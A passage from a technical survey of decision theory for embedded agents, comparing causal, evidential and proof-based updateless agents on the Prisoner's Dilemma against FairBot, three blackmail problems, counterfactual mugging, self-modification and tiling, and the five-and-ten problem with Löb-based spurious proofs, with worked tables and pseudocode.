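A causal agent can use the opponent's source code to estimate p more accurately, but defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is. FairBot's action depends on what PA proves about the agent's program. The agent's move does not alter that program, so intervening on the move does not change FairBot's action. The causal agent therefore defects, and FairBot also defects because PA, if sound, cannot prove that the agent cooperates. Two causal agents with identical code defect against each other even if they check that they are identical and conclude that they will act alike.

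The result changes if the action node is the choice of which program to submit. FairBot reads the submitted text, so that text causes FairBot's response. Against FairBot, submitting another FairBot earns 2 and submitting DefectBot earns 1, so a CDT programmer submits FairBot. Program equilibrium is thus compatible with CDT when the program is being written. The two theories differ on what an agent should do when it has already been written and is choosing its move.

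### UDT against a program other than itself

FairBot is not a UDT agent, because its programmer has already chosen mutual cooperation as the goal, whereas UDT has to work out the best outcome from U(). In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called the case of identical programs and payoffs trivial, and the case of different programs moderately difficult. He said the proposed solutions for different programs worked only because they favoured one outcome in advance, as cooperation by Löb's theorem does.

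A reader asked about an opponent that cooperates if and only if the agent makes the same move. Slepnev interpreted this as an opponent that cooperates if the proof system proves the two moves are equal, which is FairBot's condition in another form. He argued that his 2011 agent would give up and the opponent would defect, but withdrew the argument when the reader found a mistake in it.

The level-by-level method from modal UDT, in which PA counts as proving whatever was true at every earlier level, can settle such cases. For the ordered search against FairBot, trying C before D, the calculation runs as follows:

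| Level | First successful check | UDT agent | FairBot | UDT agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C leads to 3 | C | C | 2 |
| 1 | D leads to 3 | D | C | 3 |
| 2 | D leads to 3 | D | D | 1 |
| 3 | C leads to 2 | C | D | 0 |
| 4 and later | none | C | D | 0 |

From level 4 on, the agent finds no proof about either action, so it returns the first action on its list, C. FairBot finds no proof that the agent will cooperate, so it defects. The agent gets 0, the worst possible payoff, while the causal agent gets 1. The agent would also get 1 if its default were D. If the search instead tries D before C throughout, PA proves that C leads to 0 and proves no outcome for D, so the agent again cooperates and gets 0.

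This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which promises only the best *provable* outcome. In the same calculation for the 2011 agent against the opponent in Slepnev's example, the agent gives up and the opponent defects, so Slepnev's first conclusion was right even though his argument for it was wrong.

Slepnev thought unequal payoffs were even harder, and said that he and his colleagues had "no foothold at all" there. Two players with different payoffs maximise different quantities, so they run different programs even if their method is the same. SMK suggests that such players could choose a policy before considering which player they are. Each would then adopt "cooperate as player 1, cooperate as player 2", which would make the game symmetric again.

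This works when the payoffs are similar, but not in general. Suppose player 1 has the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, while player 2 has 30, 20, 10 and 0. If the agent is equally likely to be either player, mutual cooperation has an expected payoff of (2 + 20) / 2 = 11. Cooperating as player 1 and defecting as player 2 has an expected payoff of (0 + 30) / 2 = 15. The best policy now gives player 1 the worst payoff, although multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten changes neither player's preferences. Barasz and colleagues identify a related obstacle in games with several attractive outcomes. The natural counterparts of FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems, and their method does not determine which outcome the players should agree on.

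### Cooperation from evidence instead of proof

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that cooperate without proofs or access to source code. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about an environment separate from itself. The paper's *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. Evidence about its own behaviour can then also be evidence about how other agents behave, for instance if the agents have a common origin or have arrived at similar solutions to the same problem.

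The agent chooses by conditioning on its action, as in EDT. Against an exact copy, cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, so the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. Against an opponent it expects to match it 80 per cent of the time, the figures are 1.6 and 1.4, so it still cooperates. It can learn this percentage from experience, whereas a proof searcher needs someone to write it into U(). Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximately best responses to their own beliefs, provided that their initial beliefs give the true universe positive probability. The beliefs they respond to include any correlation between their own actions and those of others.

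Evidential reasoning also responds to correlations that don't come from a shared computation. In the earlier town, which has equal numbers of Norwegians and Italians, each resident plays against someone of the same nationality but does not know that nationality matters. If 90 per cent of Norwegians and 10 per cent of Italians cooperate, two players' choices match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. An evidential agent that knows only this figure values cooperating at 1.64 and defecting at 1.36, so it cooperates. If U() represents the opponent as a fixed habit that does not depend on A(), the average opponent cooperates half the time whatever A() returns. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 2, so the proof-based agent defects, as the causal agent does.

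## Three blackmail problems: separating policy choice from logical counterfactuals

Proof-based UDT differs from CDT in two ways. It chooses a policy before taking any observation into account, and it evaluates each policy by supposing that its program returns it, which applies to every copy of the program. In the usual versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent learns nothing relevant before it acts, so only the second difference matters. Soares and Fallenstein describe three blackmail problems that separate the effects of these differences. In each, an AI researcher demands $100 million from a wealthy program that trades on the stock market. The researcher is known to be honest and can predict from the program's source code whether it will pay. Sums below are in millions of dollars.

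### Evidential Blackmail

There are rumours about the head of a company in which the agent has invested. The agent puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4 per cent, and a scandal would cost it 150. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts how the agent would respond to a message asking for 100. The researcher then sends the message in only two cases:

- There is no scandal, and the agent would pay.
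- There is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

The message explains this rule but does not reveal which case holds. An evidential agent reasons that, given the message, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of 100, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of 150. It therefore pays. Over all the cases that could arise, this is a very expensive habit:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
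|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | message arrives, loses 100 | no message, loses 150 | 99.6 + 0.6 = 100.2 |
| Refuse if asked | no message, loses 0 | message arrives, loses 150 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |

Paying never prevents a scandal. It only gives the researcher a reason to write when there is none.

The causal agent refuses. If, after reading the message, it assigns probability s to a scandal, it expects to lose 150s by refusing and 150s + 100 by paying.

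The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an evidential agent with enough self-knowledge would usually avoid this kind of mistake, and Soares and Fallenstein offer the problem as an exception. Here an observation creates a correlation, whereas hearing the forecast in the earlier umbrella example removed one. Before the message arrives, the agent's willingness to pay is uncorrelated with the scandal. The message depends on both, so once the agent has read it, each becomes evidence about the other.

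An evidential agent that chose its policy before reading the message would compare the two rows of the table and refuse. UDT also refuses, because its world program averages over the scandal and PA proves a result of −100.2 for paying and −0.6 for refusing. But a proof searcher would pay, as EDT does, if its world program began with the message already delivered under the researcher's rule, because PA would then prove that paying leads to −100 and refusing to −150.

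### Counterfactual Blackmail

In the second problem, the researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least 150 each. The virus stays inactive for a day after release, and the agent can stop it only by sending 100 within that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

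Once the virus is out, paying costs 100 and refusing costs 150, so the causal agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An evidential agent also pays, since neither choice is evidence that the virus is absent. (If the researcher never errs, refusing at this point has probability zero and EDT cannot evaluate it. A tiny chance of error is enough to give it a value of −150.)

Soares and Fallenstein's remedy is a causal agent that chooses policies. The policy is the marked node in its graph, with an arrow to the researcher's prediction. Setting the policy to "pay" leads the researcher to release the virus, and the agent loses 100. Setting it to "refuse" prevents the release and the agent loses nothing, so it adopts the policy of refusing.

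This works only if the agent chooses before it updates on seeing the virus. Everitt and colleagues prove that once a causal agent has conditioned on its history so far, intervening on its whole future policy gives the same prediction about its next observation as intervening only on its next action. So an agent that has already updated on the virus gains nothing by choosing a policy instead of a single action.

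Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher's predictions are imperfect. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly with probability c and releases the virus whenever the prediction is "pay". An agent that pays loses 100c on average, and one that refuses loses 150(1 − c), so refusing is better if c is above 0.6. At 90 per cent accuracy, the average loss is 90 for paying and 15 for refusing. The 15 comes from cases where the researcher wrongly expects payment and releases the virus, and the agent loses 150 by refusing when it could have lost 100 by paying.

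### Retro Blackmail

The third problem has the same virus and the same demand, but the researcher now works from a stolen copy of the agent's original source code. The agent has a chance to modify itself after the theft and before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher takes this into account.

Now a causal agent that chooses policies pays. Nothing it does can affect the contents of the stolen copy, so its graph has no arrow from its policy to the prediction. If r is its probability that the researcher predicts payment, its expected loss is 100r under a policy of paying and 150r under a policy of refusing. Paying is therefore better unless the agent is certain that the researcher predicts refusal (r = 0), in which case the policies tie and it could refuse.

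Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make the same point about Newcomb's problem. The policy CDT favours in advance depends on how far in advance it chooses. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing whenever the agent chooses its policy after birth.

Soares and Fallenstein run the proof search on a simplified Retro Blackmail, without the chance to self-modify. Let A2() be the stolen copy:

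```
def U():
    predicted = A2()
    actual = A()
    if predicted("virus") == "refuse":
        return 0
    return -100 if actual("virus") == "pay" else -150
```

The search starts with the best outcome, 0. It finds no proof that the policy of paying leads to 0, because the copy would pay too and the researcher would release the virus. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, since the copy would also refuse. The agent therefore refuses. An outcome of −150 would require the agent and the copy to return different policies.

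The same program describes Counterfactual Blackmail, because the program doesn't specify when the theft happens. In the causal graph, the time of the theft determines whether there is an arrow from the policy to the prediction, and therefore whether the agent pays.

### Which part of UDT does the work

The table shows how each agent responds to a demand in the three problems, with its expected loss in brackets:

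| Agent | Evidential Blackmail | Counterfactual Blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | pays (100.2) | pays (100) | pays (100) |
| CDT | refuses (0.6) | pays (100) | pays (100) |
| CDT choosing policies | refuses (0.6) | refuses (0) | pays (100) |
| EDT choosing policies | refuses (0.6) | refuses (0) | refuses (0) |
| Proof-based UDT | refuses (0.6) | refuses (0) | refuses (0) |

In Evidential Blackmail, an agent can avoid paying either by reasoning causally or by choosing its policy before the message arrives. UDT relies on the early choice. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the early choice makes the difference, because the two causal agents differ in nothing else. In Retro Blackmail, an agent considering a different policy must also suppose that the researcher's copy of it follows that policy.

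That supposition need not involve proofs. An evidential agent that chooses policies treats its own refusal as evidence that the copy refuses, and it does as well as UDT in all three problems. Retro Blackmail is therefore more an argument against causal intervention than for proof search. The two updateless agents act differently in other problems, such as the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma in the town of Norwegians and Italians, where a correlation exists but the other player's choice does not depend on A().

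CDT can also refuse without choosing policies if it is unsure whether it is the real agent or a simulation. Suppose the researcher predicts by simulating the original code, and an agent that sees the virus thinks it is equally likely to be either. Suppose also that it expects its counterpart to pay and that, if simulated, it cares about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, paying makes the researcher release the virus, which costs the real agent 100, while refusing costs nothing. If it is the real agent, paying costs 100 and refusing costs 150. Paying therefore costs 100 on average and refusing costs 75, so CDT refuses.

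This extends Neal's treatment of Newcomb's problem, and Cooper and colleagues ask how far the approach can go. They prove that if the behaviour of predictors and copies varies smoothly with the agent's policy, then CDT, given suitable beliefs about being a simulation, always permits the advance policy that is best by evidential standards. The method can fail when a small change in the policy makes someone else's behaviour change abruptly. For example, a researcher facing a randomising agent might release the virus only when the probability of payment exceeded some fixed threshold.

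### Counterfactual mugging

In the blackmail problems, the agent's policy affects whether it ever faces the demand. Counterfactual mugging removes this feature, since a fair coin decides whether the agent faces the choice. As described earlier, the predictor asks for $100 on heads, and on tails pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. *Towards a New Decision Theory* writes the problem as a function of the coin. With A2 as the predictor's model of the agent, it becomes:

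```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and A("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and A2("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

An agent that updates on seeing heads maximises P("heads") alone, so it refuses to pay. An updateless agent maximises 0.5 × P("heads") + 0.5 × P("tails"), so it pays. Both agents can use the same proofs about P, but the updateless agent keeps the second term after seeing the coin. The LessWrong post *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* treats this as the essence of the theory.

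The obvious objection is that paying is irrational for anyone who knows the coin landed heads, because the $100 buys nothing and the $10,000 was available only if the coin had landed tails. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) concedes that paying seems absurd from this position, and sets up the problem to rule out two simple reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it cannot bind itself in advance, for example by signing a contract with a penalty for refusing. The predictor will never return, so a reputation for paying is worthless.

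One commenter in the discussion asks the reader to imagine that the coin had landed tails. The predictor says it would have given you $10,000, but its simulation of you refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argues that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y must do X when Y comes up. An objector can agree that it is good to be such a person before the toss, yet deny that this gives someone who has seen heads a reason to pay.

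The objector's position costs more in a symmetric version of the problem. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and also pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gains nothing. The objection still applies to both results, because paying costs $100 and changes nothing else. The objector can still defect, treating the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma between the agent that sees heads and the agent that would have seen tails.

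Another commenter on Nesov's post raises a different difficulty, a second predictor called "No-mega" that pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise, a policy of paying gains $4,950(1 − p) on average and a policy of refusing gains $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. No-mega still matters after Nesov's predictor has appeared, because an updateless agent cannot use that observation to revise p. Its choice depends on how likely it considered each predictor before it met either.

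Updateless agents can still learn from evidence. In another example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white. The policy with the best average score assigns red a probability equal to the proportion of red balls left, as an updating agent would.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) construct a version of counterfactual mugging that shows when the two kinds of agent agree. The payment is now $10 and the prize $100. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the best policy is to pay only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. Ten heads in a row raise that probability to 11/12, so the agent refuses. If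 the predictor instead considers what the agent would have done after every possible run of practice tosses, the best policy is to pay regardless of what the agent has seen. The updateless agent thus acts on the evidence when the predictor's reasoning takes that evidence into account.

### What a causal agent would rewrite itself into

A causal agent can often foresee that following CDT will lead to a bad outcome. Everitt and colleagues add a contract to Newcomb's problem. For $300,000, the agent can bind itself to pay a $2,000 penalty if it two-boxes. An agent that has signed will one-box, because the penalty exceeds the extra $1,000 from two-boxing. If the agent can sign before the prediction, CDT recommends signing, and the agent ends up with about $700,000 instead of about $1,000. If the prediction has already happened, CDT recommends against signing, because signing costs $300,000 and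 cannot fill the box. Their evidential agents one-box without needing the contract.

An agent that can edit its own code can bind itself without a contract. It is tempting to conclude that the choice of decision theory hardly matters, because a causal agent would repair itself. Soares and Fallenstein test this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in four steps:

1. The agent may modify itself.
2. Someone copies it.
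3. Each copy may modify itself.
4. The copies play each other.

At step 1, an agent that modifies itself to cooperate causes both copies to cooperate and earns 2 instead of 1, so CDT recommends the change. At step 3, the copies are causally separate, so a copy that modifies itself to cooperate does not affect the other's move and loses 1. CDT therefore recommends no change. The agent has the same goal at both steps, but its choice can affect less at step 3.

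At any time t, CDT therefore recommends permanently adopting whichever policy was best according to causal interventions made at t. Suppose a causal agent rewrites itself this way at noon. One blackmailer copied its old code at 11 a.m., and another copies the new code at 1 p.m. The rewritten agent refuses the second blackmailer, because its choice at noon affected the code that blackmailer copied. It pays the first, even if the two threats are identical and arrive together, whereas UDT refuses both.

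Rewriting itself again will not help the causal agent, because it regards the stolen copy's behaviour as independent of its own. It therefore expects a modification that makes it refuse all retro-blackmailers to achieve nothing if the copy would refuse, and to turn a loss of 100 into a loss of 150 if the copy would pay. With r again as the probability that the researcher predicts payment, the agent would pay up to 50r to avoid the modification. Soares and Fallenstein note that r could consistently be 1, in which case the agent would give up $49 million to stay as it is.

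If an evidential agent were offered the same modification before any threat, it would accept, because accepting is evidence that the copy accepts too. A causalist can reply that the causal agent is right to decline, because nothing it does after the theft can change what the researcher has read. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, except that the agent chooses its code rather than which boxes to take.

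### Which updateless agents would leave themselves alone

Soares and Fallenstein treat a CDT agent's incentive to abandon CDT as a defect, and Demski and colleagues ask which updateless agents avoid it. They say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them over time. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Earlier work on tiling studied agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but Löb's theorem prevents such agents from proving their own proof systems sound. Demski and colleagues instead consider agents that maximise expected utility conditional on their own choices.

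UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses the best response to the observation it has received, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy. The difference matters for an agent that must press a red or a green button twice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. Before the second press, someone erases its memory of the first and tells it that this is the second. If q is its probability that it presses green on the other occasion, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). UDT 1.0 therefore presses red if q is below one third, and can end up with $5. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green twice.

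The tiling result for UDT 1.1 has a short proof. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another in which the agent only pretends to make the change and then acts as the changed agent would. The two policies produce the same outward behaviour and so have equal utility, which means the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent cannot work out all its future choices in advance.

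UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately, so it does have to trust itself. Demski and colleagues first prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair and the agent faces no coordination problems like the one with the buttons. They call the second assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent already thinks its decisions are good.

Their third theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. Each modification may change only one response. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions it will take, and expects that making one choice won't change which other choice is best. It must also value its future choice at least as highly as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit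 that it is strong. They present all their results as preliminary sketches.

None of the theorems covers a proof searcher, but the argument for UDT 1.1 partly carries over. If PA can prove that a self-modifying policy and its plain counterpart have the same outcome, the ordered search cannot find a better outcome by self-modifying. It could still return the self-modifying policy if that policy came first on its list.

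## Five-and-ten: how a proof searcher can talk itself into the worse action

The problems so far involve a predictor, a copy or another program. Five-and-ten has none of these. Action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

A causal agent sets its action node to 1 and then to 2, calculates utilities of 5 and 10, and takes action 2. Knowing its own code does not interfere with this calculation, because the intervention replaces whatever rule produces the action.

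From the text of U(), PA can prove both "A() = 1 → U() = 5" and "A() = 2 → U() = 10". A proof searcher that relied on these would also take action 2. But it could instead rely on a *spurious proof*, a valid proof of a claim about an action's result that is true only because the agent doesn't take that action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a version in which the agent takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 would turn out badly, and it can prove this because it takes the 5. Löb's theorem turns this apparently circular reasoning into a valid proof.

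### A proof that makes itself true

*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent with a provability oracle and no chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action whose kept utility is highest, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action.

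Suppose the agent checks 5 first for action 1 and 0 first for action 2. Let P be the statement "if A() returns 1, then U() returns 5, and if A() returns 2, then U() returns 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. Both first checks then succeed, so the agent keeps 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2.
2. The agent therefore returns 1, and U() returns 5.
3. This makes P true. The first half has a true "if" part and a true "then" part, and the second half has a false "if" part.
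4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3 from the text of the two programs, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent therefore takes the 5. PA has not proved anything false, since the agent does return 1. PA also proves that action 2 leads to 10, but the agent stopped checking action 2 when it found the proof for 0.

Step 1 depends on the search order. Benson-Tilsen points out that if the argument worked regardless of the order, it would also give a proof in PA that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

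He also works out which orders cause the problem. For each action, the agent keeps either the true utility or the first one it checks. PA proves a false utility only for an action it rules out, and it then proves every utility for that action, including the first on the list. With 0, 5 and 10 as the possible utilities, the agent's payoff in five-and-ten is:

| First utility checked for action 1 | 0 first for action 2 | 5 first for action 2 | 10 first for action 2 |
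|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that checks 0 first for both actions gets 10 only because ties go to action 2. If action 1 gave 10 and action 2 gave 5, the same agent would take action 2 and get 5. In simple worlds like these, the utility depends only on the action, and PA can prove what it is. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only search orders that guarantee the best result in every such world are those that start with the highest possible utility for each action.

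*Embedded Agency* argues that an agent only 95 per cent certain that it faces five-and-ten can still go wrong in the same way within that 95 per cent. This is a reply to the common suggestion that a realistic agent would avoid the problem because it would always be somewhat uncertain. Experience may not correct the mistake either, since an agent that always takes the 5 never sees what the other action pays.

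### A hostile supplier of proofs

In 2010, Slepnev suggested that a realistic agent would check proofs supplied by others. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) showed how this could go wrong. He wrote it after Nesov and another reader asked for a formal example, and he credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

His agent receives a proof p and checks it. If p is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it decides by some other method. The agent cannot receive a proof that mentions A(p), because the proof would have to contain its own text and more. Slepnev therefore adds a program Q that generates the proof, so that the proof can refer to A(Q()) instead:

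```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10

def A(p):
    if p proves, for some a and u, that
       "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    decide some other way
```

Let X be the statement "if A(Q()) returns 1, then U() returns 5, and if it returns anything else, U() returns at most 5". Q searches all PA proofs in order and returns the first proof of X it finds. If PA proves X, then Q finds the proof, A accepts it and returns 1, and U() returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its condition is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it also proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes the 5.

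The agent would also have accepted the natural proof that action 2 is best. Q differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in that it ignores this proof and searches for a specific different one. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent cannot safely use just any source of valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to choose arbitrary actions.

The same thing can happen without hostility. Suppose U() runs a long computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to work through this computation. The spurious proof for action 1 can skip it, because the agent never reaches that part of the program. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same searcher could pick the right action because of a spurious proof.

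### What each repair guarantees

The 2010 agent limits the length of the proofs it considers. It reads every proof of up to L symbols, then takes the action with the highest utility it found. A spurious proof that action 2 leads to 0 does no harm, because the agent keeps reading. If PA is consistent and L is large enough to include the natural proof that action 2 leads to 10, the agent gets 10. If that proof is longer than L, the agent may take the 5 even without a spurious proof.

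**A limit that the agent sets itself.** Slepnev and Nesov also found a version that needs neither an oracle nor a fixed limit. It has three steps:

1. Search until there is a proof of some utility for each action. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs.
2. Look through all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ symbols for one that the agent does not take some action. If there is one, take that action.
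3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

Suppose that in five-and-ten, step 1 found a spurious proof that action 2 leads to 0. L is probably greater than the length of U(), since a proof must at least state its conclusion, so the natural proof that action 2 leads to 10 is much shorter than 10ᴸ. Action 2 can't lead to both 0 and 10, so the two proofs combine into a short proof that the agent does not take action 2. The agent would find that proof in step 2 and take action 2, making the proved statement false. This can't happen in a sound proof system, so step 1 finds only the natural proofs, and the agent gets 10.

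The argument fails if the natural proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. When L is 1,000, that means a natural proof at least about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols long. The guarantee also depends on how U() is written, because another program that returns the same value may need much longer proofs.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* hoped to use proof length to define spurious conditionals, counting a conditional as spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" part or to prove its "then" part on its own. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such criterion by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

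**Searching from the best outcome down.** Checking outcomes from best to worst avoids comparing proof lengths, but it requires an oracle and a list of outcomes with a best one at the top. In five-and-ten, the agent first checks whether PA proves, for either action, that it leads to 10. PA proves this for action 2. It could prove it for action 1 only by proving that the agent doesn't take action 1, and PA would be unsound if the agent then took it. The agent therefore gets 10 whichever action it checks first. More generally, it gets the best provable outcome. *A different angle on UDT* gives this ordering as the reason an agent that evaluates itself never finds a harmful spurious proof.

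If PA is sound and proves a utility for every action, an agent with the chicken rule takes the action with the highest utility, even if there are infinitely many possible utilities. In Benson-Tilsen's analysis, the rule is equivalent to putting a symbol for infinity first in every list of utilities. PA proves that an action leads to infinity only if it proves that the agent doesn't take that action, and the agent then takes such an action.

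Benson-Tilsen still considers the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The obvious probabilistic version would be to take any action that has probability zero, but in at least one framework that assigns probabilities to logical statements, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

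### Evaluating another program

In an earlier example, High was better than Med, but the ordered search recommended Med to a program that always returns Low, because PA proves that the program doesn't return Med. The other repairs don't help, because they make the agent respond to what PA proves about it, and this program returns Low regardless.

*Third-person counterfactuals*, by Fallenstein, separates the two uses of "what if". A *first-person* counterfactual is about an action the agent is considering for itself, and a *third-person* one is about what another agent could have done. Fallenstein suggests that for a given program and world, action a leads to outcome o if two conditions hold:

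- PA proves that if the program takes a, the outcome is o.
- PA does not prove that the program avoids a.

For the program that always returns Low, this definition assigns no outcome to Med or High, because PA proves that the program returns neither. Fallenstein considers this reasonable. The program is so simple that any "Low" in the world's code might or might not count as a call to it, so it's unclear what would change if the program returned Med. The definition also assigns no outcome to an action when PA does not determine a single one.

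Fallenstein calls a program and its world *fully informative* if the definition gives an answer for every action. Modal UDT then picks the action with the best outcome under the definition, because it searches from the best outcome down. The definition can still give the wrong answer, and the chicken rule helps explain why.

### The worlds in which the agent acts differently

A *model* of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Other models also contain infinitely large numbers, and in some of these, an infinitely large number counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. "PA is inconsistent" is true in such a model, even though PA is consistent.

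PA proves exactly the statements that are true in all its models, so it proves "If A() returns 1, then U() returns 5" whenever U() returns 5 in every model where A() returns 1. Fallenstein calls these models the "impossible possible worlds" that modal UDT uses to evaluate its actions.

Take the agent with the chicken rule in five-and-ten. If PA rules out neither action, the agent finds 5 and 10 and takes action 2. PA can verify this, so in every model where the agent takes action 1, it must do so because of the chicken rule. Suppose the rule checks action 1 first:

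1. In a model where the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't.
2. PA can verify that it has this proof. From the agent's code, it can then prove that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves both that the agent takes action 1 and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent in that model.

If the rule checks action 2 first, the agent can take action 1 only in a different kind of model:

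1. In this model, PA does not rule out action 2, since the agent would otherwise take it immediately. PA is therefore consistent, because an inconsistent system would rule out everything.
2. The agent takes action 1 because PA rules it out. PA can verify that it has this proof.
3. According to the code, an agent for which PA rules out action 1 takes action 1, unless PA has also ruled out action 2. Since PA proves that the agent avoids action 1, it also proves that PA rules out action 2.
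4. PA therefore proves that PA rules out both actions. It also knows that the agent takes one of them, so it proves its own inconsistency.

So the conditional about action 1 describes either a world where PA is inconsistent or one where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. The calculation for the ordered search in the Low, Med and High example gave the same two possibilities. Describing such worlds does no harm in five-and-ten, because action 1 yields 5 in them as it does in the real one, but it causes problems when the payoff depends on what PA can prove.

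### When the strange worlds pay differently

Fallenstein constructed a problem with two actions and three outcomes, which we can call best, middle and worst:

| | PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1 | PA proves that the agent avoids action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | best | worst |
| Action 2 | middle | middle |

If PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because PA cannot prove that the agent avoids an action it takes. A program that simply returns 1 gets this outcome, but Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets the middle one.

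To see why, let C be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that the agent does not take action 1". By the rules of the problem, C is equivalent to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome".

1. Suppose PA proves C, and suppose the agent takes action 1.
2. PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent must have taken action 1 because PA proved that it leads to the best or the middle outcome.
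3. PA also proves C, so it proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. The agent can get only one outcome, so PA proves that it avoids action 1.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

If the agent took action 1, by C, PA would have proved that it doesn't, so PA would be unsound. The agent therefore takes action 2.

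The level-by-level calculation for modal UDT shows where the bad forecast comes from:

| Level | First successful check | Agent's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 leads to best | 1 | worst |
| 1 | action 2 leads to best | 2 | middle |
| 2 and later | action 2 leads to middle | 2 | middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, which stands for a world where PA is inconsistent. In that world PA proves everything, including that the agent avoids action 1, so the outcome is the worst. Modal UDT uses this result to predict what would happen if it took action 1 in the real world.

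Fallenstein's definition does not reveal the mistake. PA proves exactly one outcome for each action and rules out neither action, so the problem is fully informative. Under the definition, action 1 leads to the worst outcome and modal UDT chose correctly. By contrast, in a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't, PA cannot prove a single outcome for either action, and the definition gives no answer.

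The causal agent can succeed here, depending on what it believes about itself. Let the outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0, and let p be the agent's probability that PA proves it avoids action 1. Intervening on the agent's action does not change what PA proves, so action 1 is worth 10(1 − p) and action 2 is worth 5. If p is below one half, the agent takes action 1 and gets 10; if p is above one half, it takes action 2. In the second case, if the agent is an ordinary program that halts, PA can prove by retracing the run that the agent avoids action 1, so the agent was right to think such a proof likely.

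One could blame Fallenstein's world for punishing the agent for what PA proves about it. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a variant of five-and-ten that does nothing of the kind:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10":
        return 1
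    return 2
```

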